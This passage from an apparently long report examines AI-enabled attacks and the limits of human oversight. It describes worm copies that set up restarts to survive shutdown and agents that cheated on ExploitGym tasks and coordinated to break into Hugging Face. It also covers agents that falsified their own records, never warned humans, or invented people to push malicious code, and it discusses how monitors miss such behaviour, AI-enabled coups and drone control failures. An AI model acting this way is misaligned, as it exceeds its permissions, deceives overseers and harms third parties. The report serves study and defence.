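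Guan and colleagues excluded this run from their main results because the passwords had made spreading so easy. The failed shutdown is still informative because they overlooked a copy even though they had built the worm, owned all the machines and could log in to every one.

In two other runs, a copy set up its machine to restart the worm if someone stopped it, although its instructions did not include this. The researchers had to remove these restart mechanisms separately.

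Even a fairly reliable shutdown may leave a copy running. If it works on each copy 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that it stops all of 20 copies is only 36%. Raising its reliability to 99% increases that chance to 82%, but with 100 copies, the same 99% reliability gives only a 37% chance of stopping them all. One surviving copy may be enough to restart the spread, so the operator has to stop every copy.

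A worm's creator could build in a stop order, since copies like those in Toronto already exchange messages. One order could reach every copy still in contact. A copy that had lost contact would not receive it, and one that had rewritten the relevant code might not stop. The creator would also need to find out whether any copies were left, which on a real network would mean checking machines that belong to other people.

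The copies in Palisade's chain would have been harder to stop than those in the main Toronto runs. Each had its own model and instructions, so switching off the first machine in Canada would not have disabled the last copy in India. Palisade warns that an agent spreading this way would have no "single off switch". Its researchers could end the experiment because they controlled all four machines.

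## Intrusions run by many AI agents and few people

The worms in Toronto and the copies in Palisade's chain attacked only machines that researchers controlled. AI agents have also broken into real organisations, sometimes for attackers and sometimes without the company that ran them knowing. In some of these cases nobody was watching the agents, and that problem needs a different remedy from having too much to watch.

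### A spying campaign with a few human decisions

In November 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002 and described as Chinese state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

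The people chose the targets and decided which data to take. Otherwise, they mostly approved moves from one phase to the next, such as from surveying a network to attacking it, or from finding passwords to using them. They were largely absent between these decisions. The agents sent thousands of requests, often several a second, so nobody could have approved each one.

The attackers still had to check results because Claude often overstated what it had found, for example by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as secret. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But spies can tolerate many such errors, since trying a useless password takes little time.

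Outside experts doubted the 80 to 90% figure, which depends heavily on what one counts. If a person makes five decisions and software carries out 5,000 steps, the software has done 99.9% of the steps, but that was also true of older scanning tools. Researchers quoted by Ars Technica that month compared the agents to hacking programs that have automated such work for years. One of them, Dan Tentler, doubted that attackers could get such reliable work from a model that often frustrated other users. The break-in at Hugging Face eight months later had no human attacker, which makes his doubt hard to defend. The 80 to 90% figure still rests on Anthropic's reading of its own records.

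Anthropic was monitoring its users but did not notice this group's activity until mid-September 2025, after some of the intrusions had succeeded. Over the next ten days, it closed accounts as it identified them.

### One criminal and eight computers

TrendAI Research's *Six Minutes to Compromise* (2026) analyses 200 session logs from a Russian-speaking criminal who worked through Gemini CLI, an AI agent from Google, between 19 March and 21 April 2026. His botnet, a group of hijacked computers controlled by one attacker, consisted of eight machines in a dental clinic. He would ask in Russian which computers were online or what files the doctor had, and the agent sent the commands and reported back.

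The man wrote 11% of the text in the logs and the AI wrote 89%. TrendAI Research also puts the AI's word count at twelve times his, although 89 divided by 11 is about eight. Both figures are weak evidence of who was in control, because a one-line order can produce pages of output. The division of labour is better evidence, since the man set the direction while the AI wrote all the code and ran all the commands.

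The logs also show how little he supervised the agent. On 23 March he told it to move the botnet to a new server, and six minutes later the server was running. He then took a break. When he returned an hour and a half later, the agent reported that none of the hijacked computers had connected. The agent eventually found that the old server was interfering, and the computers reconnected after he shut that server down. The move took two hours and forty minutes, and for much of that time he did not know it had failed.

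One person could easily have watched eight computers, which is well within the fan-out that researchers have measured for drones. The AI replaced his skill more than his attention, and he chose not to supervise it. The model sometimes limited what he did. When he asked for a self-spreading program to infect as many machines as possible, it refused, and he dropped the idea.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

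OpenAI uses ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models can attack software. In July 2026 it started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them began leaving each other messages on an internal server that supplied software packages. Between 8 and 13 July they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

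No person ordered the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes them as searching for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fake success.

The agents organised themselves much as a swarm does. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those posted on the message board while that agent was active. The recipients often passed parts of the work to others. Agents posted words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid disrupting each other's work. Some risked failing their own task to run an experiment for the group. The agents went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access in several parts of it in under 13 hours.

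OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before the attack. The dates in this table come from OpenAI.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using an earlier message board, and agents with forbidden internet access | Nothing that ended it; agents were still posting in June |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which they traced to an ExploitGym run that was using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
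| 5 July | The package server had failed under the agents' traffic, and someone had created an unauthorised account on it | Took the server offline, replaced it and restricted access; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity on the server | Investigated, then stopped ExploitGym |
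| 20 July | Hugging Face users' passwords and keys among the agents' files | Told Hugging Face, which had already cancelled two of them |

In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) highlights that OpenAI learned its own agents were responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials, a week after the attack ended.

### Why nobody at OpenAI stopped it sooner

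The agents were fast, but people still had time to intervene. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July and first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers 88 hours later.

Before the attack, OpenAI's security monitoring worked and people responded to its alerts. The responders on 27 June found the message board, so the problem was how they interpreted it. An agent that scans a network during a hacking test may look as if it is doing the test. OpenAI says that when the server failed in July, the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

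During the attack, the most important monitoring was largely missing. OpenAI already used AI monitors to read its models' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but mainly for agents that write code for its staff, not for research runs like these. Nobody was reading the message board either. The alert on 19 July was triggered when agents interfered with OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. Without that interference, OpenAI might have taken even longer to notice the attack.

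Wijk and colleagues searched the records for attempts to alert a human. They found that none of the agents had warned anyone, although agents briefly considered it in three to six cases.

Many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and Hugging Face, not OpenAI, cut off the rest on 13 July. Even after OpenAI knew what had happened, it took time to stop the research model behind most of the activity. Staff reported every run of that model family shut down by 23 July, but found another version on 29 July. The researchers in Toronto had similarly overlooked a copy of their worm.

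Most of this account of who knew what comes from OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. The investigators give 26 June as the formal start, but say nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. They also had no mandate to assess OpenAI's response, so they did not review the decision to let the run of 27 June continue.

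OpenAI has since extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to training and test runs. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. It expects the staff it calls about a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a system that would end a test if nobody answered, since in July the agents could carry on without an answer.

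OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this judgement after studying the attack in detail, and a monitor more easily catches behaviour its designers have already seen. The claim also assumes that staff would have stopped the run, which the responders in June did not do.

### The 122 runs at AISI

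The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lost track of some agents later the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attacked simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. In ten of the runs, agents also acted against real people and organisations, 19 times in all.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the Hugging Face attack, took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press for the code's approval, but one of the project's human maintainers refused. AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

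The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving one of its systems. The team began reading the agent's records within minutes and had ended all the runs within about an hour. OpenAI's account of the runs with its model gives the same date and response time. The response may have begun as much as three days after the first unsanctioned action. AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

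It would not have been hard to find more staff for a test of this size. At half an hour per run, skimming all 122 runs would take 61 hours, or about four working days for two people. But someone reading the runs one at a time might still have missed a connection between them. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, along with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

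### Reading 70,000 messages

Nobody at OpenAI or AISI was trying to read everything the agents wrote, so nobody fell behind in reading it. If OpenAI had tried, the work would quickly have overwhelmed a small team.

One person spending 30 seconds on each of the 70,000 messages would need about 583 hours, or 73 eight-hour days, to read them all. The agents posted them in a little over five days. To keep up, OpenAI would have needed five people reading at all times, which would take about fifteen people in three daily shifts, and more on 11 July, when the traffic peaked.

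Thirty seconds per item is also optimistic, because the agents wrote in dense abbreviations that Wijk and colleagues found hard to interpret without a lot of context. About 6,000 of the items were files, which the agents had split into more than a million fragments. Without software to reassemble them, a reader would have faced 1.2 million entries, which would take 10,000 hours at thirty seconds each.

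The messages also contain only what the agents told each other. To learn what each agent did, a supervisor would have to read its transcript, the full record of its reasoning and actions. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If each had just one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one. Reading all of them would take 65,000 hours, more than thirty years of full-time work.

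The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, so they had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing. This made the inquiry possible, but these agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much for three people to read. The investigators ran twelve automated searches for different kinds of behaviour and did not have time to read much of the results from three of them, including the search for agents evading security checks.

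The AI readers also made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had falsified records of their own actions found 96 but overlooked another, the agent that had started the main message board. The readers tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and so described some plainly malicious acts too kindly. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them.

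Falsified records are a problem for any monitor that relies on them. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Wijk and colleagues did find altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, though only in small and obvious tests. Both statements can be true if the monitors read a different record from those transcripts. The investigators looked for subtler tampering and found none, but they caution that skillful tampering would be hard to detect.

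### Missed cases and false alarms

If software picks out the most worrying 2% of the 70,000 messages, one person can read the resulting 1,400 in less than 12 hours. But someone has to find the message board before software can filter it. OpenAI's harder task was to spot the first few agents that misbehaved among tens of thousands that might have.

Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents over five days, and its monitor flags 1% of those that behave well. That is about 300 false alarms, or one every 24 minutes. If staff use the full 30 minutes that OpenAI now allows for a severe alert, checking takes 30 hours a day, so at least two people have to be on duty at all times. If they cannot rule out one alarm in ten, they will also pause about six harmless tests a day. People who deal with that many false alarms may start to dismiss alerts quickly, including a real one.

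The company could make the monitor less sensitive. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, staff would get only six false alarms a day, but the monitor would usually miss more real cases.

How much a missed case matters depends on how many agents misbehave. More than 50 agents joined the main message board within hours of its first message. Even a monitor with only a 10% chance of catching each agent would have a 99.5% chance of catching at least one, if the chances were independent. Catching one would be enough to reveal the board. Stopping a worm is harder because people have to find every copy.

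However, the chances are probably not independent. Most of the agents on the board ran on the same model and used it in similar ways, so a monitor that misclassified the first agent's messages as normal work might well misclassify those of the next fifty. And a lone agent that acts only once would get past such a monitor nine times out of ten. AISI's case was closer to this, since most of the unsanctioned actions came from a single line of activity by one agent.

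Staff could also read the riskiest runs first. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, which no model had ever solved, made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. A supervisor with time for only a fifth of the runs could have started with those tasks. Starting with unsolved tasks would have worked less well at AISI, where some agents took unsanctioned action even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

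## What this changes in who can attack and at what scale

When Brundage and colleagues published their forecast in 2018, they knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI. They expected AI to let more people carry out attacks, let each attacker carry out more of them, and make it worth attacking victims whom attackers had previously ignored. They also expected attacks to become harder to trace and identical AI systems to sometimes fail together. There is now some evidence on each prediction, though it is much better for malware than for drones.

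### More attackers and smaller victims

The Russian-speaking criminal with eight hijacked computers in a dental clinic depended on AI, since an agent wrote all his code. But criminals could rent malware long before AI could write it, and nobody has counted how many of today's attackers couldn't have attacked without AI.

More groups began attacking with drones before AI played much part. Hamas and the Islamic State attacked with drones flown by people, which Brundage and colleagues attributed partly to cheap hobby aircraft. The trade site DroneXL reports that a Mexican cartel, the CJNG, uses both drones and AI tools, but not that AI flies the drones.

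The prediction of more frequent attacks rests on a trade-off between quantity and quality. A fraudster can send the same clumsy email to a million people, or spend a day researching one person to write a convincing one. If AI does the research, the fraudster can send convincing emails in bulk. The spying campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 fits this pattern, although it had far more targets than successful break-ins.

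Cheaper attacks also make poorer victims worth attacking. Suppose, for illustration, that trying to break into a small firm earns a criminal $500 on average, including failed attempts. Hiring an expert for two days at $400 a day would lose the criminal $300 per firm. If an AI agent did the same work for $50, the criminal would make $450. The attack on the dental clinic is weak evidence for this prediction, because criminals attacked small businesses before AI too.

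Tracing attacks has turned out to be easier in some cases and harder in others. Brundage and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that kills a finance minister with a hidden bomb. The police trace the robot to a shop where someone paid in cash, but can trace it no further. Attackers who use a commercial AI model leave more evidence. Anthropic could study the spies through its account records, and TrendAI Research had logs of the criminal's conversations with his agent. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private hardware leaves no such records with an AI company.

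The break-in at Hugging Face was hard to trace because no person had ordered it, a reason the forecast had not considered. Investigators usually assume that somebody knows who carried out an attack, even if that person won't admit it.

### The other five jobs

The Straits Times puts the number of people needed to control and maintain a small drone at up to six. If piloting is one of six equal jobs, automating it cuts the labour by a sixth, so an army with 600 people could run 120 drones instead of 100. In general, if software takes over a share *s* of the work, the same people can run 1/(1 − *s*) times as many drones, provided they have enough of everything else. To run six times as many, the army would have to automate five of the six jobs.

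This may understate the benefit because pilots are harder to replace than people who carry batteries. If a pilot needs six weeks of training and each of the other five people needs one, the whole team needs eleven weeks. Automating the piloting would save more than half of that.

A pilot who flies one drone at a time also limits how many can be in the air. Suppose each flight lasts 20 minutes and the rest of the team can prepare a drone every five minutes. The team can have one drone in the air with one pilot, or four if the drones fly themselves. Automating the pilot's job could therefore matter a great deal in a short attack, even though it removes only a sixth of the staff.

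But automation can also create work. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that armies that adopt AI will probably need more formal procedures to make it work, and that their administration could become too complex to manage. For example, when the enemy starts using a new kind of truck, someone has to collect pictures of it, retrain the software, test the result and update every drone.

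Each extra drone also needs its own airframe, battery and explosive charge, however good the software is. Brundage and colleagues discuss how easily attackers can obtain some of these. The rest of this table is inference.

| What an attack needs | State | Armed group | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airframes | Can order thousands | Can adapt commercial drones or get them from a foreign sponsor | Can afford a few |
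| Explosives | Has military stocks | Depends on theft, smuggling or a sponsor | Faces legal controls and a high risk of discovery |
| Launch sites | Has bases and vehicles | Can use territory it controls | Has few places to launch many drones unnoticed |
| Maintenance | Has trained crews and spare parts | Has small workshops | Must do it alone |
| Intelligence on targets | Has satellites, spies and scout aircraft | Has local informants | Relies mostly on public information |

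AI can help attackers gather intelligence, for example by searching aerial pictures for vehicles, but it does much less to help them get explosives. Brundage and colleagues describe controls on explosives in developed countries as reasonably effective, and note that security services foil many attacks, including some while the attacker is trying to buy materials.

A drone attack can still require a lot of work after the flying is automated. In Operation Spiderweb in 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bombers with 117 drones that it had hidden in trucks and launched near Russian air bases. President Zelensky said each drone had its own operator and the operation had taken more than eighteen months from the start of planning. Better software could have replaced most of the operators, but someone would still have had to get the drones into Russia.

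States therefore have the most to gain from automated piloting, since they can get the other inputs in bulk. Brundage and colleagues expected armies and police forces to keep their lead in resources and technology. Yet they thought some of the most worrying attacks might come from individuals and small groups who have unusual aims and are hard for the authorities to anticipate. Such people don't need a hundred drones to do serious harm, and a city can't afford to protect every street as well as its airport.

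More drones do not always help the attacker. The Straits Times reports that the large number of small drones in Ukraine has so far favoured defenders, who can see an advance and strike it from a safe distance. The newspaper suggests that swarms could reverse this by concentrating force quickly, but the swarms used there have been too small to test the idea.

### When skill was the scarce input

Attackers have needed skilled people to work on each network. They have never needed AI to make more copies of their malware, because each extra copy costs almost nothing.

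AI can therefore save a larger share of the labour in a cyberattack than in a drone attack. Anthropic's disputed estimate is that AI did 80 to 90% of the spies' work. If that share also held for working hours, one person could run five to ten times as many attacks. Automating one of the six drone jobs would let the same number of people run only 1.2 times as many. The gain in the spying campaign was probably smaller than five to ten times, because people still had to check the agents' exaggerated claims, and more break-ins produce more stolen data to read.

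With a worm that can reason, like the one built in Toronto, the attacker doesn't have to work on each victim at all. The attacker is still limited by the number of poorly protected machines and, if the worm carries its own model, by how many of those machines have enough computing power to run it.

People with bad intentions but little ability may gain the most from AI. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that a difficult attack requires both ability and motive. If AI supplies the ability, people who have only the motive may start to attack. Amodei was writing about terrorism and mass killing, but the argument also applies to malware.

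Sabotage like Stuxnet is harder to carry out, because a criminal with a good AI model still lacks a copy of the plant's control equipment for testing and a contractor to carry the malware across the air gap. For now, AI probably does more to increase the number of ordinary break-ins than to make this kind of sabotage possible for everyone.

Defenders can use the same AI. Brundage and colleagues point out that software for finding flaws is useful to both sides, and a software company has the advantage of being able to search its own code before anyone else sees it. It can also copy a fix as easily as an attacker copies malware. Its customers still have to install the fix, which many failed to do before WannaCry. Amodei sees at least some hope that defence can keep up with attack in cybersecurity, and less in biology. He adds that a country with much more powerful AI than its rivals could still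 overwhelm their defences.

### Soldiers who can refuse

A government that wants to use force against its own citizens normally needs many people to carry out its orders. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. According to Lawfare, an American legal publication, some of the special forces soldiers retreated instead of continuing the assault, and a few left their weapons behind.

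Amodei argues that autocrats are limited by how far their own people will go. He fears that AI could remove this check, because automated weapons would have no such limit. In democracies, he worries mainly that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He imagines swarms of millions or billions of armed drones, though he acknowledges that most of the weapons used in Ukraine are not fully autonomous.

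Later in 2026, Amodei made the comparison with soldiers more explicit in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained people would be more likely to object to. He suggested that a court or legal review panel could control an off switch for such weapons, or that developers could train the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight.

The South Korean case shows why the training would be difficult. The writer in Lawfare argues that the soldiers had a duty to refuse even though their orders were not plainly illegal, because the president was using the army against his political opponents. A drone programmed to reject only plainly illegal orders might have obeyed. To do what those soldiers did, it would have needed to recognise a political abuse of power while its commander told it the operation was lawful.

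Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar extended the argument beyond drones in *AI-enabled coups*, published in 2025. They describe three routes by which a small group could seize power:

- A head of state replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader.
- Someone at an AI company builds in a secret loyalty, which military robots carry through their security tests and act on later.
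- A few people keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade and hack their way to power.

In each case the plotters need far fewer willing helpers than in an ordinary coup. Filan (2025) therefore begins his interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, by asking how people stage a coup without AI.

Automation can weaken people's power to refuse to take part in an attack even when it removes few jobs, if the jobs it removes belong to the people who see the target. Present-day drones still need many people. With five people per drone after piloting is automated, a force of 10,000 drones would take 50,000 people, any of whom could refuse to help. But they may not all know what the drones are for. A technician who charges batteries may learn of the target only from the news, whereas the soldiers in Seoul could see that they were entering a parliament.

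Soldiers are also an unreliable check. CASLA Institute's *The Moral Hazard of the AI Soldier* opposes robot soldiers but concedes that people panic, commit atrocities and mistake civilians for fighters. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. They believed it was descending towards them, although the ship's computer system had recorded it climbing. In the Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?*, a co-founder of Foundation, which makes robot soldiers, claims a "moral imperative" to send robots to war instead of people. He has a commercial interest, but fewer soldiers would die.

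These replies are stronger for wars abroad than for repression at home. A robot that makes fewer mistakes than a soldier may spare civilians on a battlefield. But if a president orders an attack on parliament, the robot's accuracy makes things worse, because the order is wrong.

A reader who commented on *AI-enabled coups* raised a different problem. Anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it, since there are no longer enough loyal people to control it, and might end up handing power to the machines. That risk might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one would go ahead and expose the country to rule by machines, a worse danger than a dictator.

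Amodei doubts that other countries' nuclear weapons would be enough to keep a drone army in check, partly because a government might be unwilling to use them against a drone swarm. Rival swarms could restore a balance between countries, but each government could still use its own swarm against its citizens. This last point seems right, since deterrence between states has done little to protect people from their own rulers.

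The Decoder reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun and David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, have accused Anthropic of exaggerating dangers to influence regulation. Anthropic also supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, so it has interests on both sides. Its motives are a good reason to doubt its forecasts of how powerful AI will become, but they don't affect what happened in Seoul.

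### One mistake in every machine

A swarm can also do great harm by accident. Suppose that each of a hundred drones has a 1% chance of mistaking a certain bus for a military truck. On average, one drone per mission will make the mistake. If the errors are independent, ten or more drones will make it in fewer than one mission in a million. But if all the drones run the same software and see the bus in the same way, all hundred will make the mistake in one mission out of a hundred.

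The average number of errors is the same in both cases, so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy for either swarm. A buyer would also need to know whether the drones fail on the same pictures. Real swarms probably fall between these extremes, because drones with identical software still see a vehicle from different angles.

An enemy can also cause a shared error on purpose. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an image of a stop sign with a few pixels changed, which a person would recognise immediately but an AI system might take for something else. Whoever finds such a weakness in one drone can exploit it in every copy. This adds to the sceptics' case against relying on swarms. Responsible Statecraft's *What happens if the robot army is defeated?* urges the US military to pause before committing to autonomous weapons.

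There is no public record of a whole armed swarm failing in this way, which is unsurprising because the largest combat team of known size has three drones. The closest large case is the attack on Hugging Face, because most of the agents on the message board ran on the same model. But they also persuaded and directed each other, so the shared model was probably only part of the reason so many joined in.

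Older automated weapons have killed friendly forces after misclassifying their aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery, which fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles, shot down a British Tornado jet after its software classified the jet as an incoming missile. Both crew members died. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

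Paul Scharre, who co-wrote the 2018 forecast, argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that the danger of an autonomous weapon depends on how much damage it can do before a person corrects it. Officers had days between the two Patriot accidents to look for the cause, although they did not prevent the second. If a hundred drones with a similar flaw attacked together, they might do most of the damage before anyone knew about it.

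Using different software on different drones would make them less likely to all fail together, but only if the programs were trained on data that really differed. It would also make the swarm more expensive to test and harder to coordinate.

### Fighting before anyone can phone

Two automated forces can also trigger attacks by each other. Scharre compares this danger with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes as trading programs reacted to the market and to each other. An automatic five-second pause on the Chicago futures exchange helped end the fall. Opposing armies have no equivalent of an exchange, which can stop the traders on both sides of a deal.

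Two swarms on either side of a border might each be programmed to return fire within two seconds. One drone could then set off an exchange by mistaking a flash of sunlight for a shot. If the two leaders need fifteen minutes to reach each other by phone, the swarms have time to fire 450 shots.

Most small attack drones can strike only once, so they would soon run out. If each side had a hundred and the sides took turns launching one every two seconds, the fight would end in less than seven minutes. This would limit the damage, but the leaders would begin their call with 200 drones gone, perhaps many people dead, and no clear idea of who had started the fight. The greater danger is that one of them then orders an attack with larger weapons. Malware that retaliated automatically would not be limited by ammunition.

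No known war has started this way, and the combat drones used in Ukraine mostly depend on people to choose their targets. Armies could also forbid their swarms to return fire without permission, but they would risk losing them to an enemy that had not done the same. If the leaders agreed to stop fighting while drones were still flying, their orders would have to get through the other side's jamming.

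## Ways to monitor and stop drones

A drone's owner can stop it by sending an order over the command channel, by programming what it does if that channel fails, or by setting limits before launch. Outsiders, such as the police or an opposing army, control none of these. They can rely on identification signals and no-fly limits, which an owner may be able to avoid, or they can jam the drone or bring it down.

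### Abort orders

An abort order, which tells drones to stop their attack, needs a working link to the drones and an operator who knows when to send it. The drones also need a way to recognise a genuine order, or an enemy could end any attack by sending a fake one.

Cryptography solves most of the forgery problem. The operator's console signs each order with a secret key, and the drone checks the signature before it obeys. In a public-key system, the drone carries a different key that can check signatures but not create them, so an enemy who takes apart a crashed drone still can't forge an order. Each order also has to include a number or a time so that the enemy can't record a genuine abort order one day and replay it the next.

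An enemy who stole the operator's key could stop a hundred drones with one message. An army could limit the damage by using ten keys, one for every ten drones, but a thief could take all ten if they were stored in the same console. Giving the keys to ten officers would make theft harder, but would also make it harder to stop the whole swarm quickly.

Blocking an order is easier than forging one, because a jammer doesn't need a key. Repeating the order helps if messages get lost at random. If each transmission has a 50% chance of reaching any given drone, sending the order fourteen times gives a 99% chance that every drone in a swarm of a hundred receives it at least once. But a jammer that drowns out the link will block all fourteen transmissions.

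Even a genuine order that gets through may come too late. A drone flying at 72 kilometres an hour covers 20 metres a second, so if the order arrives two seconds before impact, the drone has only 40 metres to turn away.

### Rules and limits the drone carries with it

DJI (2025), the Chinese drone maker, says it was the first to make drones that fly home automatically when they lose contact with their controllers. This suits a camera drone, but an army may not want a hundred drones with live warheads to return at once. If the drones land where they are, whoever finds them gets the weapons. If they disable themselves in the air, they fall on whatever is below. If they circle, they need a second rule for when their batteries run low.

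Limits set before launch also work without a link if the drone has the information to apply them. A time limit needs only an onboard clock, which a jammer can't affect. An area limit needs the drone's position, which is harder to find when an enemy jams satellite navigation. A limit on the type of target needs software that can recognise such targets, and in the Pentagon's Swarm Forge trials some of the software proposed attacks on civilian pickups.

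A limit on the number of strikes is hard to apply to a swarm. Most small attack drones can strike only once, so the limit has to cover the whole swarm. If a commander allows ten strikes and the drones keep a shared count, a swarm that splits into two groups may carry out twenty, because each group counts separately. The commander could instead authorise ten particular drones before launch. This needs no shared count, but there will be fewer than ten strikes if some of those drones crash on the way.

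### A hundred drones and the wrong depot

Suppose an army launches 100 drones at a depot 20 kilometres away, which its officers believe is full of ammunition. At 72 kilometres an hour, the drones will take 16 minutes and 40 seconds to arrive. The officers lose their link to the drones after five minutes. Five minutes later, they learn that the depot holds no ammunition and that families are sheltering there.

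The table shows what each of the owner's mechanisms would do. The last four rows assume that the drones keep operating when they lose the link.

| Mechanism | What the drones do | What happens at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Abort order | Never receive it | Depends on the lost-link behaviour |
| Return | Turn back after five minutes | No attack |
| Land | Come down 6 kilometres from the launch site, with their warheads | No attack |
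| Circle | Wait for the link until their batteries run low | No attack, unless the next rule is to carry on |
| Disable themselves | Fall 6 kilometres from the launch site | No attack, but danger to anyone below |
| Carry on | Arrive on time | All 100 attack |
| Area limit | Find that the depot is inside the permitted area | All 100 attack |
| Time limit of 20 minutes | Arrive with more than three minutes to spare | All 100 attack |
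| Target limit: ammunition depots | Match the building to stored pictures, which don't show who is inside | Probably all 100 attack |
| Limit of ten strikes | Ten attack and the rest do not | Less damage, but people may still die |

The families are safe only if the drones turn back when they lose the link. Even then, the families are safe by luck, because the drones would also have turned back from a real ammunition depot. If the drones carry on, the officers' best remaining option may be to warn the people in the depot, which would mean telling the enemy about the attack.

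### Stopping when jammed

An army has to decide what a drone should do when it receives no orders. If the drone attacks unless told to stop, an enemy can jam its signals and prevent the army from calling off a mistaken attack. If the drone needs continuous permission to attack, jamming can stop the whole swarm. Better cryptography can't solve this problem because it protects only the messages that arrive.

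One compromise is for the console to send each drone a signed permission that expires after five minutes, and to renew it every few seconds. A drone covers 6 kilometres in five minutes, so a jammer beside the target with a range of 4 kilometres would not stop the attack. However, nobody could call off a drone inside the jammer's range. With a one-minute permission, mistakes would go uncorrected for less time, but any jammer with a range of more than 1.2 kilometres could protect the target.

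In the depot example, a five-minute permission would have run out ten minutes after launch, when the drones were still 8 kilometres away. A fifteen-minute permission would have let them attack. An army could reasonably choose a long permission for attacking a warship at sea and a short one for attacking a building in a town, where people come and go.

### Identification and no-fly limits

Outsiders first need to know whose drone it is. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally requires drones to have Remote ID, which broadcasts a drone's identity and location by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The FAA calls this a "digital license plate", according to GAO's *Drones* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors. Flying's *FAA Remote ID Rule for Drones Takes Full Effect* lists exceptions for recreational drones under 0.55 pounds (250 grams), flights in certain approved areas, and some home-built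 drones.

Three American universities used Remote ID sensors to study more than 6,000 flights. *Three Take-Aways From the FAA's Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study* (McNabb, 2025) reports that the sensors detected drones reliably only within a mile. A drone flying at 72 kilometres an hour covers that distance in about 80 seconds. Barely half of registered commercial drones and about a third of recreational ones were broadcasting Remote ID. An attacker can choose not to broadcast, and the police can't treat silence as a sign of danger while so many harmless drones are also silent.

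Police have also been slow to get access to Remote ID. In 2024, GAO found that the local forces it contacted knew little about the system. By January 2026 the FAA had built a tool that lets authorised users look up a drone's registration, and in March it demonstrated an application to police at a conference. The Department of Homeland Security had expected to finish its own application by the end of August 2025, but GAO still lists its recommendation on that application as open.

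No-fly limits can work without police. DJI introduced them in 2013 in its firmware, the software built into a drone. The drone compared its satellite position with a map and would not fly into restricted areas. But in 2015, DJI announced that users with verified accounts would be able to unlock some of these areas (Fortune, 2015).

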